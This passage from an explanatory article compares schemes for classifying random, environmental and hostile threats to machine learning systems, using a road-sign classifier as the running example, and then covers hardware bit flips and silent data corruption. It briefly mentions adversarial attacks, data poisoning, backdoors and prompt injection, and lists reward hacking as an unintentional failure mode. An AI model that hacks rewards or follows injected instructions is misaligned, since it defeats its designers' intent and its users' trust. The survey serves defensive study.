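# Random, environmental and hostile threats to machine learning systems: how they are classified and why the classes overlap

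## What counts as a vulnerability, a threat and a risk in a learning system

Security and safety engineers often sort threats to a machine learning system by where they come from. A random threat is a chance disturbance, such as a stray particle that flips a bit in a memory chip. An environmental threat is a change in the system's surroundings that nobody aimed at it, such as fog or a new population of users. A hostile threat, which much of the literature calls adversarial or malicious, comes from someone who acts to make the system fail or leak information. The labels vary, but all the schemes depend on two older terms from computer security, vulnerability and threat. Engineers disagree about what those terms cover, and under some definitions only the hostile class contains threats.

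### The parts of a learning system

A conventional program follows rules that a programmer wrote. In machine learning, engineers choose a general mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, its parameters, and let an algorithm set those numbers from examples. Take a classifier that reads road signs for a car. The engineers collect photographs of signs, each with a label such as "stop" or "speed limit 50", and these labelled photographs are the training data. The function f takes a photograph and returns a score for every kind of sign; the highest score is its answer. A loss function measures how far the scores lie from the correct label. Training is a search for parameters θ that make the average loss over the n examples small:

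(1/n) Σ loss(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the i-th photograph and yᵢ is its label. The usual search procedure, gradient descent, calculates whether raising or lowering each parameter would reduce the loss, moves every parameter a small step in that direction, and repeats. The result is a trained model, a file of numbers that nobody wrote by hand.

In the car, the model is one component among several. A camera takes the picture, software crops and rescales it, the model runs on a chip with its own memory, and further software decides whether to brake. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the training algorithm, the model object it produces and the whole system. Any component can have a weakness, including the sensors and the monitoring tools. In one of the paper's cases, an adversary tampers with the benchmark data the owner uses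 to check performance but does not change the model. The model seems to be getting worse, so the owner spends time and money retraining it.

### The standard definitions

Most of the vocabulary comes from documents about ordinary computer systems. The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a threat as "any circumstance or event with the potential to adversely impact" an organisation, individuals or the nation through an information system. A threat source, which causes threat events, is either "the intent and method targeted at the exploitation of a vulnerability" or a situation and method "that may accidentally exploit a vulnerability". A vulnerability is a weakness that a threat source could exploit, either in the system itself or in the procedures and controls around it. Risk is a measure of how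 far a possible event threatens someone, and it typically depends on the event's likelihood and the harm it would do.

NIST separates source from event because several sources can produce the same event. A server can go offline because of a denial-of-service attack, a malicious administrator, an administrator's mistake, a hardware fault or a power failure. With the road-sign classifier, the event might be the car mistaking a stop sign for a speed-limit sign, and the source might be a particle strike, wet snow on the sign or a person who put tape on it. NIST uses the term "predisposing condition" for a circumstance that raises or lowers the chance that an event, once under way, does harm. Its examples include a building's location in a flood-prone region. For the classifier, a long snowy winter where the carmaker sells most of its cars would be a predisposing condition.

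The ISO/IEC 27000 family, the international standards for managing information security, has terser wording. The 2014 edition, quoted in the IADC Lexicon (a glossary for the drilling industry), defines a threat as the "potential cause of an unwanted incident" that may harm a system or organisation. GDPR-Text reproduces notes from the same family that tie information security risk to the possibility that "threats will exploit vulnerabilities" in the information an organisation holds and so harm the organisation. DataGuard, a compliance vendor, defines a vulnerability as a "weakness of an asset or control" that one or more threats can exploit. Citations of ISO for these terms should include the edition, because the fifth, "Overview and vocabulary" (ISO, 2018), dropped some definitions from the fourth. ISO27001security's page *ISO/IEC 27000* lists a sixth edition, from 2026, titled only "Overview".

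The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, has its own glossary, *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (RFC 4949; Shirey, 2007). It defines a threat as "a potential for violation of security" and a vulnerability as a flaw or weakness that "could be exploited to violate the system's security policy". A security policy is, roughly, the rules about what the system must protect and how. When a threat is realized, Shirey calls the event a "threat action", and complains that people often say "threat" when they mean the action or the vulnerability.

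Safety engineers also use the word "hazard" for a condition that can lead to harm, whether or not anybody intends it. Ice on the camera lens is a hazard in their terms and a threat source in NIST's. A collection of definitions of threat from Fraunhofer, the German research organisation, includes a NATO definition that combines the two vocabularies. It describes an "all hazards approach to threat" that covers accidents and natural hazards as well as deliberate attacks.

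### Whether a threat needs an attacker

Several definitions of these terms cover only hostile actors. *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems* (Tidjon and Khomh, 2022) defines a vulnerability as a software or hardware flaw that "threat actors" can exploit for malicious operations such as data theft and destruction. Its evidence is limited in the same way, since it comes from 89 attack scenarios and from security flaws in machine learning software. An oil and gas industry definition in the IADC Lexicon requires "an informed intent (such as terrorism) to inflict harm or loss". Shirey also records a narrower sense in which a threat is the ability and intent of a hostile entity.

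On this reading, neither fog nor a bit flip is a threat to the road-sign classifier. If no attacker could exploit the model's poor performance in fog, that performance is not a vulnerability either. It may be a defect, but not one for the security team to handle.

NIST's inclusion of accidental sources and Shirey's main definition support a second reading, in which a threat need not involve intent. Shirey divides threats into intentional and accidental ones, with the latter including human error, equipment malfunction and natural disaster. Random and environmental threats count as threats only on this reading, so any scheme that sorts threats by origin presupposes it. "Exploit" is then an awkward verb because it implies intent, and it is more natural to say that snow triggers a weakness.

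The narrow usage has some justification. NIST notes that knowing an attacker's capabilities, intentions and targets helps an organisation narrow down the events worth considering, but no such knowledge exists about fog. Some of the reasoning that security engineers use about attackers also doesn't apply to fog. Shirey observes that even an easily exploited vulnerability may be tolerable if an attacker would gain little from it, but fog can cause a crash without anyone gaining from it. However, the harm to the car's owner is the same whatever the source, and Shirey holds that a complete security architecture deals with accidents as well as attacks.

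A third definition does not require an exploiter. The CERT Coordination Center, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that handles reports of software flaws, counts as a vulnerability any conditions or behaviour that make it possible to break a security policy, whether the policy is written down or only understood. The possible causes it lists include software defects, design decisions, environmental changes and unexpected interactions between systems. Spring and colleagues use this definition, and so does *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023), a report on a workshop that Georgetown and Stanford researchers convened in July 2022. Both works are mainly about attacks, even though the definition also covers other causes.

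A change in the environment can trigger a weakness that the road-sign classifier already has, as snow does, or create a new one. Spring and colleagues, borrowing an example from their co-author Allen Householder, point out that buildings had no aeroplane-related vulnerabilities before aeroplanes were invented. Similarly, machine learning systems had no vulnerability to stickers on stop signs until self-driving cars began to rely on such systems to read the signs. A model can therefore become vulnerable when somebody puts it to a new use, even if its parameters stay the same.

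### Why learned models strain the definitions

All of these definitions assume that people can tell a weakness from normal operation. This is hard with a learned model, partly because errors are expected in normal operation. If a road-sign classifier misreads one stop sign in ten thousand, the error is unwelcome, but it breaks no rule that the engineers set.

Spring and colleagues suggest that acceptable error rates could themselves serve as the security policy. Suppose the carmaker accepts one misread stop sign in ten thousand. Someone who finds a sticker that makes the car misread every stop sign bearing it can violate the policy by supplying this otherwise rare input often enough to push the error rate far above the limit. A week of freezing fog could do the same without an attacker. The policy is unclear unless it specifies which signs and conditions the rate covers. A rate of one in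 ten thousand across all roads and seasons is compatible with one in fifty on foggy mornings, if such mornings are rare enough. Spring and colleagues concede that security analysts find such statistical policies difficult to reason about.

Machine learning software has ordinary bugs, such as the buffer overflow that Spring and colleagues mention in TensorFlow, a widely used library, and the usual process can handle them. But a model that misreads a sign with a sticker on it may be running exactly the code its engineers intended, with no faulty line to correct. Musser and colleagues trace such flaws to a complex interaction between the training data and the training algorithm, which is difficult to predict before training has finished. Repair may require expensive retraining, after which the model may do worse on ordinary inputs, or it may be impossible. The flaw can also be short-lived. If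 a company updates its model continually, or tunes a separate copy for each device, an attack or defence that works on one version may fail on another.

Musser and colleagues also describe deep uncertainty about what counts as a vulnerability. Their example is a person whose sunglasses make it harder for a face recognition system to identify them. The person could be attacking the system or just shading their eyes from the sun, and the image alone does not show which. If the system guards a door and must only keep strangers out, failing to recognise an employee in sunglasses is a nuisance. If its job is to spot banned visitors, the same failure defeats its purpose. Whether a weakness counts as a vulnerability therefore depends on the system's policy, and many learning systems have never had a written one.

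### A CVE number for a model flaw

Spring and colleagues tested how far existing practice could stretch with a thought experiment about what would happen if flaws in machine learning had CVE numbers. The CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) programme gives unique identifiers to publicly known software vulnerabilities, and held about 140,000 entries in August 2020. The numbers matter in practice because when US government rules tell agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, readers usually take "known" to mean listed in the National Vulnerability Database, which requires a CVE number for each entry.

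In the first version of the experiment, Spring and colleagues considered assigning a CVE number to an algorithm, gradient descent. The CERT Coordination Center had already published a note warning that attackers can force arbitrary misclassifications from classifiers trained by gradient descent, but the note had no CVE number. Spring and colleagues checked the flaw against each assignment rule. An issue is a vulnerability if the product's owner regards it as one, but gradient descent has no owner. An issue should also count if it violates a product's security policy, and here error rates could stand in for the policy. One number should cover every affected product when there is no secure way to use the underlying method, and nobody knew a secure way to train a model by gradient descent. They concluded that, by the letter of the rules, the flaw deserved a number.

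The standard severity score is based on the reasonable worst case. Because the algorithm might be steering a car, the flaw scored 10.0, the maximum. Spring and colleagues doubted that this was sensible and suspected that the scoring system was at fault. Several of the centre's analysts, including some of the authors, thought the flaw looked more like a general category of weakness than a specific vulnerability. It had no vendor, models differ in how exposed they are to attackers' inputs, and the only known remedy was defence in depth, which means layering several partial safeguards. Spring and colleagues do not settle whether the rules or the analysts' intuitions should change.

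The second version assigns the CVE number to a particular trained model. Other researchers had printed a T-shirt pattern that hid its wearer from two popular object detectors, and Spring and colleagues imagined an entry for it, "CVE-tee". This entry could give concrete advice, either to make people wear a uniform or to switch to infrared cameras, since a heat pattern is harder to make than a printed one. The drawback was that every release would come with an open entry, because as of 2020 every trained model was vulnerable to an attacker who knew its defences. One real entry, CVE-2019-8760, may already have come close to this version. It covers a vulnerability in Apple's Face ID software, which Apple fixed by "improving Face ID machine learning models".

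The second version is more useful to the carmaker, which could at least use a number for one version of the model to work out which cars to look at. A number for gradient descent would only identify a problem that nearly every classifier has.

Three years later, Musser and colleagues recommended that machine learning researchers and security practitioners experiment with extending existing security processes to cover AI, rather than create a separate system. They also expected owners to keep systems with known flaws online more often and to limit the damage, because full repair may be impossible.

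### Two meanings of "threat model"

Security engineers and machine learning researchers both use "threat model" to mean a statement of what a defence must withstand, but they arrive at that statement differently. Spring and colleagues trace the research usage to mathematical cryptography, where the author stipulates what the adversary can do and reasons from there. In operational security, a threat model comes from investigating what adversaries can do or have done.

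The most popular declared threat model in the research literature limits the attacker to small changes in the input. For a photograph, researchers treat the change as a list of numbers δ, one for each pixel value, and measure its size with an Lₚ norm, (Σ|δⱼ|ᵖ)^(1/p), which approaches the largest single change as p grows. A typical limit is that no pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by more than 8. Such limits make the mathematics tractable and have helped researchers understand how models behave, but they are less convincing as descriptions of attackers. Spring and colleagues point out that computer permissions are often all or nothing, so an intruder who can alter a file at all can alter it completely and has little reason to keep the change small. Someone who puts a sticker on an object is not bound by such a limit either, although the sticker must still work despite the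 camera, the weather and the software that crops the picture.

When researchers report that a road-sign classifier is robust under a declared threat model, they mean that it withstands attackers who stay within the stated limits. Researchers have to observe real attackers to learn whether they stay within those limits. In 2023, Musser and colleagues reported only some evidence of real-world hackers exploiting deep learning systems, with most attacks still confined to research settings. The distinction between assumption and observation also applies to threats without an attacker. An engineer can assume that at most one bit flips at a time and design for that, or can check the assumption by counting the flips in a fleet of cars.

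## The schemes that sort threats by origin

Engineers sorted threats to ordinary computer systems by origin well before they did so for machine learning. The older schemes come from dependability engineering, information security and the protection of infrastructure such as power grids. The machine learning schemes reuse some of the older labels with different meanings. For example, "environmental" covers earthquakes in one scheme, everything outside the system in another and blurred photographs in a third.

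Six incidents involving the road-sign classifier help to compare the schemes. A particle flips a bit in the chip's memory. Fog hides a sign. A vandal puts tape on another. A country introduces a new design of stop sign. A programmer makes a mistake in the code that crops the pictures, and a technician installs the wrong model file in a batch of cars.

### Eight questions about a fault

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, published in 2004 by Algirdas Avizienis, Jean-Claude Laprie, Brian Randell and Carl Landwehr, classifies faults, which it defines as the causes of errors. It comes from dependability engineering, which studies whether people can justifiably trust the service a system delivers. An error is a wrong state inside the system, and it may lead to a failure, in which the system does not deliver the correct service. If a particle flips a bit in one of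 the classifier's parameters, the wrong parameter is an error, and a misread stop sign is a failure. If the change is too small to alter any answer, the error never leads to a failure.

The taxonomy rests on eight questions about each fault, and each question has two possible answers:

- Did the fault arise during development or in operation?
- Did it originate inside or outside the system?
- Was its cause natural or human?
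- Does it affect hardware or software?
- Did someone mean to do harm?
- Did someone act deliberately?
- Was it an accident or a result of incompetence?
- Is it permanent or transient?

Eight two-way questions give 2⁸ = 256 combinations of answers, but most make no sense. A natural fault, for instance, has no intention behind it. Avizienis and his co-authors identified 31 combinations as likely.

The particle strike is a natural, transient hardware fault that originates outside the system during operation. The cropping mistake is a human-made software fault from development, and it is permanent until somebody corrects it. The wrong model file is also human-made, but it enters the system during operation. The scheme therefore covers both design errors and operator mistakes, unlike several later schemes.

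The taxonomy separates harmful intent from deliberate action, a distinction most later schemes omit. An engineer who chooses a cheap camera knowing it performs badly in fog acts deliberately but without malice. In a scheme with only the labels "deliberate" and "accidental", neither fits this decision well.

The new stop sign is harder to classify. Nobody made a mistake in designing it, and the hardware and code work as before. An analyst could call the sign an outside influence on the system, or place the fault in development because the engineers trained a model that could not handle new signs. The taxonomy allows both readings. It also defines a vulnerability as an internal fault that lets an external fault do harm, and by that definition the vulnerability is the model's inability to handle the new sign.

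They sort the 31 combinations into three large groups, which they describe as partly overlapping: development faults, physical faults (everything that affects hardware) and interaction faults (everything that comes from outside). A manufacturing defect in a memory chip is both a development fault and a physical fault. The particle strike is both a physical fault and an interaction fault.

### Several letters for one threat

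ISO/IEC 27005 is the risk management standard in the ISO/IEC 27000 family. In an annex to the first edition, ISO/IEC (2008) lists typical threats and marks each with one or more letters. D stands for deliberate actions aimed at information assets, A for human actions that can damage those assets by accident, and E, for environmental, for incidents that do not result from human action. An assessor who uses the list therefore asks first whether a person was involved, and then whether that person acted deliberately.

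Of the 43 threats on the list, 11 carry all three letters, including fire, water damage, loss of power and electromagnetic radiation. Fire presumably does because an arsonist, a careless worker or lightning can start one. Another nine threats carry both A and D, including data from untrustworthy sources and the disclosure of information. Nearly half of the threats therefore have more than one possible origin. Of the 23 with a single letter, 14 are deliberate, such as eavesdropping and theft, five are natural events, such as floods and earthquakes, and four are accidental.

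The letters do not always match their definitions. ISO/IEC marks equipment failure and software malfunction only as A (accidental), although A is supposed to cover human actions and a memory chip can wear out without anyone touching it. It marks corruption of data only as D (deliberate), although a particle strike can corrupt data without anyone intending it. By the definitions, the particle strike belongs under E (environmental), and the scheme has no separate letter for chance events.

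People can also fall under more than one letter. A second list in the same annex describes human threat sources, and its entry for insiders includes poorly trained and negligent employees as well as malicious ones. Their possible motivations range from revenge and money to unintentional errors. The entry covers the technician who installs the wrong file, whether by mistake or to get back at an employer.

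The standard covers design errors in the annex after its list of threats. This annex pairs examples of vulnerabilities with threats that might exploit them. It pairs unclear specifications for developers with software malfunction, and insufficient software testing with abuse of rights. The cropping mistake would therefore be a vulnerability, and the resulting malfunction would be the threat. ISO/IEC warns that in some cases other threats may exploit the same vulnerabilities.

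The details of the letters apply to the 2008 edition. The third edition, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security techniques — Information security risk management* (2018), still lists an annex of typical threats in its contents. The current edition is the fourth, from ISO/IEC (2022).

The British standards body, BSI, suggests a different arrangement in its description of the first edition, *BS ISO/IEC 27005:2008* (2008). Threats may be deliberate or accidental, and they may relate either to the use of computer systems or to their physical and environmental aspects. Whether a threat is environmental is then a separate question from whether it is deliberate, so arson can be classed as both deliberate and physical.

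### Two axes, and what "environment" means on them

The next scheme uses two separate questions throughout. In *The SEMA referential framework*, Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010) set out to clarify the words "security" and "safety", whose meanings vary from one field to another. When several engineering disciplines work on the same infrastructure, this ambiguity can waste time early in a design and leave some risks uncovered. They reviewed existing definitions and looked for the distinctions behind them.

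The letters of SEMA stand for system, environment, malicious and accidental. The first axis separates malicious risks from accidental ones. The second separates harm that the environment does to the system from harm that the system does to its environment. The tape on the sign is a malicious risk from the environment, and fog is an accidental risk from the environment. If the classifier detects a stop sign where there is none and the car brakes so hard that another driver runs into it, the risk is accidental and comes from the system.

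"Environment" in this scheme means whatever lies outside the boundary of the system, including hackers and vandals. The term applies whether or not a person is involved, whereas ISO/IEC 27005 defines an environmental incident by the absence of human action. What counts as environment also depends on where the analyst draws the boundary. The technician is part of the environment if the system is the classifier alone, but part of the system if it is the whole service that keeps the cars running.

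Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet applied the framework to the power grid, nuclear power generation, and telecommunications and data networks. When they placed each sector's definitions of security and safety in it, they found inconsistencies and overlaps. The framework's two axes are enough to show such differences, which was its purpose, but they are too coarse for a checklist of threats. The particle strike, the cropping mistake and the wrong file are all accidental, and SEMA has no further label to distinguish chance from human error.

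### Four kinds of threat source

NIST's 2012 guide to risk assessment has four types of threat source: adversarial, accidental, structural and environmental. *NIST SP800-30 Risk Assessment Methodology*, an outline by the internet governance body ICANN, describes adversarial sources as people, organisations or states that seek to exploit an organisation's dependence on cyber resources. *Threat Source and Event Identification*, a compliance guide by The Art of Service, classes user error as accidental, failures of equipment, software or environmental controls as structural, and natural disasters and infrastructure outages as environmental. Rolling Thunder Security's example of an accidental source is a wrongly configured firewall, which is similar to the technician's wrong model file.

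The structural class removes one oddity of ISO/IEC 27005, which is that a worn-out memory chip has to count as a human accident. The line between structural and environmental threats may still surprise a reader. A broken air-conditioning unit is structural because it is a failure of environmental controls, while a city blackout is environmental.

In the guide, the class also determines what an assessor has to find out. For an adversarial source, NIST tells organisations to assess capability, intent and targeting. An attacker who knows they lack the necessary skill, or who expects to gain nothing, will probably not start the attack. For the other three types, the assessor estimates how wide the effects could be. The assessor also estimates how likely an adversary is to "initiate" an event, or how likely a storm or hardware failure is to "occur". For storms and hardware failures, this includes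 considering how severe the event is likely to be and how long it is likely to last.

NIST labels the source of a threat, whereas ISO/IEC 27005 assigns its letters to a type of event, such as fire. NIST describes the relationship between sources and events as many-to-many, since an event can have several possible sources and a source can cause several events. Organisations may record each pairing separately because the likelihood can differ between them. The carmaker could have separate rows in its risk table for a stop sign misread because of tape and one misread because of a flipped bit. A single row marked with several letters would not show how much more likely one source is than the other.

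The guide suits a computer centre better than a road-sign classifier. An assessor could treat a foggy region as a predisposing condition, but fog itself is neither a natural disaster nor an infrastructure outage. The redesigned stop sign only makes the training data out of date, without damaging equipment or interrupting service, and none of the examples for the four types resembles that. Environmental threats in these older schemes are mostly events that flood, shake or cut off a building, but a learning system can also fail because the world no longer looks like its training photographs.

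### Schemes for learning systems

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) covers both hostile and non-hostile failures of machine learning. The researchers, from Microsoft and Harvard, noted that earlier taxonomies had covered only one or the other. They developed theirs with security and machine learning teams at Microsoft, 23 external partners, governments and a standards organisation. One aim was to show software developers and lawyers how machine learning failures differ from the conventional attacks, such as data theft, that they tended to picture. The researchers report that Microsoft changed its development process as a result, so that its engineers analyse threats to their machine learning systems before putting them into use.

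The dividing question is whether an active adversary caused the failure. The list of intentional failures has 11 entries. They include altered queries, poisoned training data, the theft of a model through repeated questions, and physical objects made to fool a classifier. The list of unintentional failures has six:

- reward hacking, in which a system that learns from rewards exploits a mismatch between the stated reward and the one its designers had in mind
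- side effects, in which such a system disrupts its surroundings while pursuing its goal
- distributional shifts, in which the system cannot adapt to a different environment
- natural adversarial examples, which are inputs that defeat the system although no attacker altered them
- common corruptions, such as tilted, zoomed or noisy images
- incomplete testing, which means that nobody tested the system in the conditions where it has to work

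Siva Kumar and colleagues also record whether the attacker in each case breaks a traditional rule about access, and in seven of the 11 cases the attacker does not. Someone who sends a doctored picture to an online classifier uses the same channel, with the same permissions, as a customer who sends an ordinary one. A security team that looks only for unauthorised access would miss these attacks. The classification is based on intention, which the system may have no record of.

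The unintentional list combines random and environmental threats. Noise in an image is often random, while the redesigned stop sign is a distributional shift. Incomplete testing differs from the other five entries because it is an omission by the engineers and could underlie any of them. By including it, the scheme partly covers errors in development.

None of the six entries covers hardware faults, which is partly explained by Siva Kumar and colleagues' definition of an unintentional failure as one in which the system produces "a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". A classifier that misreads a sign in fog fits this definition because it has carried out its calculation as designed. When a particle strike makes the calculation itself wrong, the result is not formally correct. The technician's mistake does fit the definition, since the cars run the wrong model exactly as it was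 trained, but none of the entries describes an error in operation.

Hardware features much more in *Robust Machine Learning Systems* (Shafique, Naseer and colleagues, 2021), which surveys learning systems on small devices with little memory and power, such as sensors and car computers. The survey divides robustness into security, which involves an explicit attacker, and reliability, which does not. It lists six security threats: adversarial attacks, backdoors, data poisoning, theft of intellectual property, malicious hardware components and side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from signals such as power consumption. For each threat, it notes whether the attacker gets in during hardware design, training or use. It therefore also sorts threats by time, much as the 2004 taxonomy does by separating development from operation.

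The reliability threats fall into two groups. The first is hardware faults, which may be transient, intermittent or permanent. The second, "neural network anomalies", includes fog and air pollution as well as changes in brightness, contrast or camera angle. Shafique and colleagues call both groups "environmental/natural factors", so in their usage even a bit flip is environmental. The two groups still correspond fairly well to random and environmental threats, although a camera that vibrates out of position could belong to either.

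Their formulas show how similar the hostile and non-hostile cases are. If x is a photograph and f(x) is the model's answer, they write an adversarial attack as

f(x) ≠ f(x + δx + EN), with δx ≤ ε

where δx is the attacker's change, ε is its permitted size and EN is the noise that the physical environment adds anyway. Failure from environmental noise alone is

f(x) ≠ f(x + EN)

If δx is zero, the first formula becomes the second. In both cases the picture changes and the model's answer changes with it, but an attacker chooses δx to cause an error, while fog occurs without anyone intending it.

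In their survey, Shafique and colleagues classify at least one security problem, Rowhammer, under reliability. Rowhammer is a weakness of modern memory chips in which repeated access to one row of memory cells disturbs the rows next to it. They list it among intermittent hardware faults and say in the same place that it creates a security vulnerability. It fits under reliability because of its physical cause and under security because an attacker could exploit it.

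*Robust AI*, a chapter of the online textbook *Machine Learning Systems*, comes closest to the division into random, environmental and hostile threats. The first of its three categories, systemic hardware failures, ranges from brief glitches to the complete breakdown of a component. The second, malicious manipulation, includes adversarial attacks, data poisoning and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text that a language model reads. The third, environmental changes, covers natural shifts over time in the data that a model receives. Fog and the new stop sign fit this third category, which makes it more useful for the classifier than NIST's environmental class.

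The chapter is less clear about other errors. It includes bugs, design flaws and implementation errors in the paragraph that introduces environmental changes, although a mistake in the cropping code is not a change in the environment. The correct answer to a quiz question in *Robust AI* is that "data preprocessing errors" are not one of the categories, and by that answer the cropping mistake has no category.

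Several of the cases that the chapter presents as reasons to build robust systems also fit poorly into its three categories. In February 2017 an Amazon engineer entered a wrong command during routine maintenance and shut down servers in one region of the company's cloud service, and the voice assistant Alexa stopped responding. No component had failed, nobody had attacked the servers and the incoming data had not changed. The Mars Polar Lander crashed in 1999 because its software registered the vibration of its unfolding legs as a landing and switched off the engines too early. The vibration triggered the failure, but the underlying cause was a design error.

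### The labels side by side

Whether these omissions matter depends on what counts as a threat. If a threat is an event or circumstance that acts on a weakness, a design error is usually the weakness, and ISO/IEC 27005 reasonably lists it under vulnerabilities. The distinction is harder to maintain when an error needs almost nothing to trigger it. *Robust AI* quotes an aviation directive about a bug in the Boeing 787 that could cut off all AC electrical power once the plane's generator control units had run for 248 days, with no trigger other than the passing of time.

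The argument doesn't justify leaving out operator mistakes. Installing the wrong model file is a threat under NIST's definition because it is an event that has a human source and can cause harm. The schemes for general computer systems all cover such mistakes, at least as accidents, but none of the schemes for learning systems has a class for them. A carmaker that adopts one of the newer schemes would need to add operator mistakes itself, and should also state what it means by "environmental".

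The table matches the labels to the three classes as closely as the definitions and examples allow. The last column lists what has no class of its own.

| Scheme | Random | Environmental | Hostile | No separate class for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avizienis and co-authors, 2004 | Natural hardware faults | Non-malicious faults from outside | Malicious faults | Changes in the data that involve no mistake |
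| ISO/IEC, 2008 | Split between A and E | E (environmental) | D (deliberate) | Chance; design errors, which count as vulnerabilities |
| Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet, 2010 | Accidental | Accidental, from the environment | Malicious | Chance, design errors and operator mistakes, all of which are accidental |
| NIST, 2012 | Structural | Environmental, mainly disasters and outages | Adversarial | Design errors, except as software failure; changes in the data |
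| Siva Kumar and colleagues, 2019 | Noisy images, under common corruptions | Distributional shifts | Intentional failures | Hardware faults; operator mistakes |
| Shafique and colleagues, 2021 | Hardware faults, under reliability | Neural network anomalies, under reliability | Security threats | Software design errors; operator mistakes |
| *Robust AI* | Systemic hardware failures | Environmental changes | Malicious manipulation | Operator mistakes; design errors, which appear beside environmental changes |

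## Random threats: hardware errors and noise

A threat is random when it follows a probability distribution that does not depend on the model's weak points or on the defence. Cosmic rays, for example, hit the memory chip in a car at some average rate, regardless of which parameters are important. If engineers shield the most sensitive parameters, this does not make the particles hit the next most sensitive ones more often. The distribution can be uneven, with some memory cells flipping more often than others, as long as the reason is unrelated to how a flip would affect the model. Grain in a photograph taken at dusk is also random in this sense, as are chance mistakes in labelling the training photographs.

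### What a flipped bit does to a weight

An energetic particle that passes through a memory chip can leave enough charge in one cell to turn a stored 0 into a 1, or the reverse. Engineers call this a soft error because the chip is undamaged. A worn-out cell can also change a stored bit, but it tends to fail again. If the affected cell holds part of a weight (a parameter by which the model multiplies its inputs), the road-sign classifier uses the wrong weight for every photograph until the software reloads the model.

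The size of the error depends on which bit flips. The common 32-bit floating-point format uses one bit for the sign s, eight for an exponent e and 23 for a fraction m, the mantissa:

value = (−1)ˢ × (1 + m/2²³) × 2^(e − 127)

The number 0.5 has s = 0, m = 0 and e = 126, which is 01111110 in binary. A single flip can turn it into any of these values, among others:

| Flipped bit | Part of the number | New value |
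|---|---|---|
| 0 | lowest mantissa bit | 0.50000006 |
| 22 | highest mantissa bit | 0.75 |
| 23 | lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| 30 | highest exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| 31 | sign | −0.5 |

Most weights in a trained network are smaller than 1 in size, so bit 30 is normally 0. Flipping it adds 128 to the exponent, which multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸. The model then multiplies the weight by an input and adds the product to many others. If the input is zero, nothing changes. Otherwise the product is far larger than the rest of the sum, though a later step that rescales or caps the values may hide the error. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) rates floating point as the most fragile of the number formats it compares, because exponent errors multiply a value, whereas errors in an integer only add to it.

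Experiments support this difference between bits. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) describes injecting errors into single instructions on a graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large models. Flipping bit 30 produced a wrong result with no warning in up to 23.4% of cases in the language model GPT2 and 24.2% in Llama3.2. Those rates were 26.5 and 95.8 times the rates for low-order bits, respectively. Flips in the sign bit did far less harm than flips in bit 30. Even with bit 30, most trials produced either no visible error or an error that the system detected.

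Rare bit flips still matter in a large model because it has so many bits. *RangeGuard* (2026) simulated memory errors in networks that use BF16, a 16-bit format with eight exponent bits. Flips in the sign and mantissa made little difference until about one bit in 100,000 was wrong, but flips in the exponent could be catastrophic at one bit in a trillion. At that rate, a trial contained 0.15 flips on average and the model collapsed in one trial in 100, which is roughly one collapse for every 15 flips. These averages apply only to random flips, since an attacker who induces flips on purpose would target the exponent.

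### Silent data corruption

When a chip miscalculates, the error often goes unnoticed, and the software uses the wrong value as if it were right. Engineers call this silent data corruption. Its usual cause is a defect in the silicon, which may show only after months of use. Meta (2025) reports that silent data corruption now occurs at about one fault per thousand devices, while soft errors had fallen to about one per million. Particle strikes, which cause soft errors, are the textbook example of a random hardware error, but on these figures they are a minor part of the problem in a large data centre.

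*Veritas* (Chatzopoulos, Karystinos and colleagues, 2025) also gives a defect rate of one in a thousand for ordinary processors. Two of the researchers work at Meta, so this is not fully independent confirmation. They add that no public data exist on how often programs in large fleets produce corrupted results. The defect rate doesn't measure this, so a carmaker can't use it to predict how many photographs will go wrong.

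Training runs allow a rough estimate of how often hardware errors occur, because thousands of chips work on one calculation for weeks while engineers monitor it. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites Meta's experience with 16,000 GPUs, where hardware failed about every 2.78 hours and silent corruption caused roughly 1.4% of the failures, or about one every eight days. The paper also cites an earlier Google figure of one event every one to two weeks. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), a report on a family of language models, found that about 0.25% of training steps looked suspicious enough to repeat and that 6% of the repeats revealed hardware corruption, or about 15 steps in every 100,000. These are all minimum figures, because they exclude corruption that went unsuspected.

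At ByteDance, where many of Zheng's co-authors work, ten training runs started from the same saved copy of a model. The loss jumped in the first two runs, not in the next two, and then in four of the last six, at different steps from before. A bug in the code would usually cause a jump at the same step each time, so the engineers suspected the hardware, took the machines offline and confirmed that a GPU was defective. Other cases took longer to recognise, and Zheng and colleagues report that engineers often spent days or weeks looking for bugs in correct code.

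Hardware faults can damage a model in different ways. Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, injected faults into the matrix multiplications of language models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Some faults produced NaN ("not a number"), the code for an undefined result, which spreads to every later calculation that uses it. Others caused a brief jump in the loss, or left the parameters permanently different from those of a run without faults. NaN is easy to spot, but Meta considers corrupted gradients harder to deal with because the numbers look valid and training seems to progress without the model improving.

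Engineers who simulate such faults often flip single bits, assuming that every bit is equally likely to flip and that flips are independent. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, using a detailed simulation of a data-centre GPU with permanent defects. About half of the wrong values were zero. Only 1.01% were NaN or infinity, so software that checks for those would miss nearly all of the errors. Among the bit flips, fewer than 40% involved only one bit, and the exponent bits flipped least often. The errors also recurred at regular distances in memory. For this kind of defect, the usual simulation therefore includes too many of the dangerous exponent flips and too few errors that affect several values together. The exact pattern may differ on other chips, but calling a fault "random" does not justify assuming that every bit is equally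 likely to flip.

### Noise in the camera

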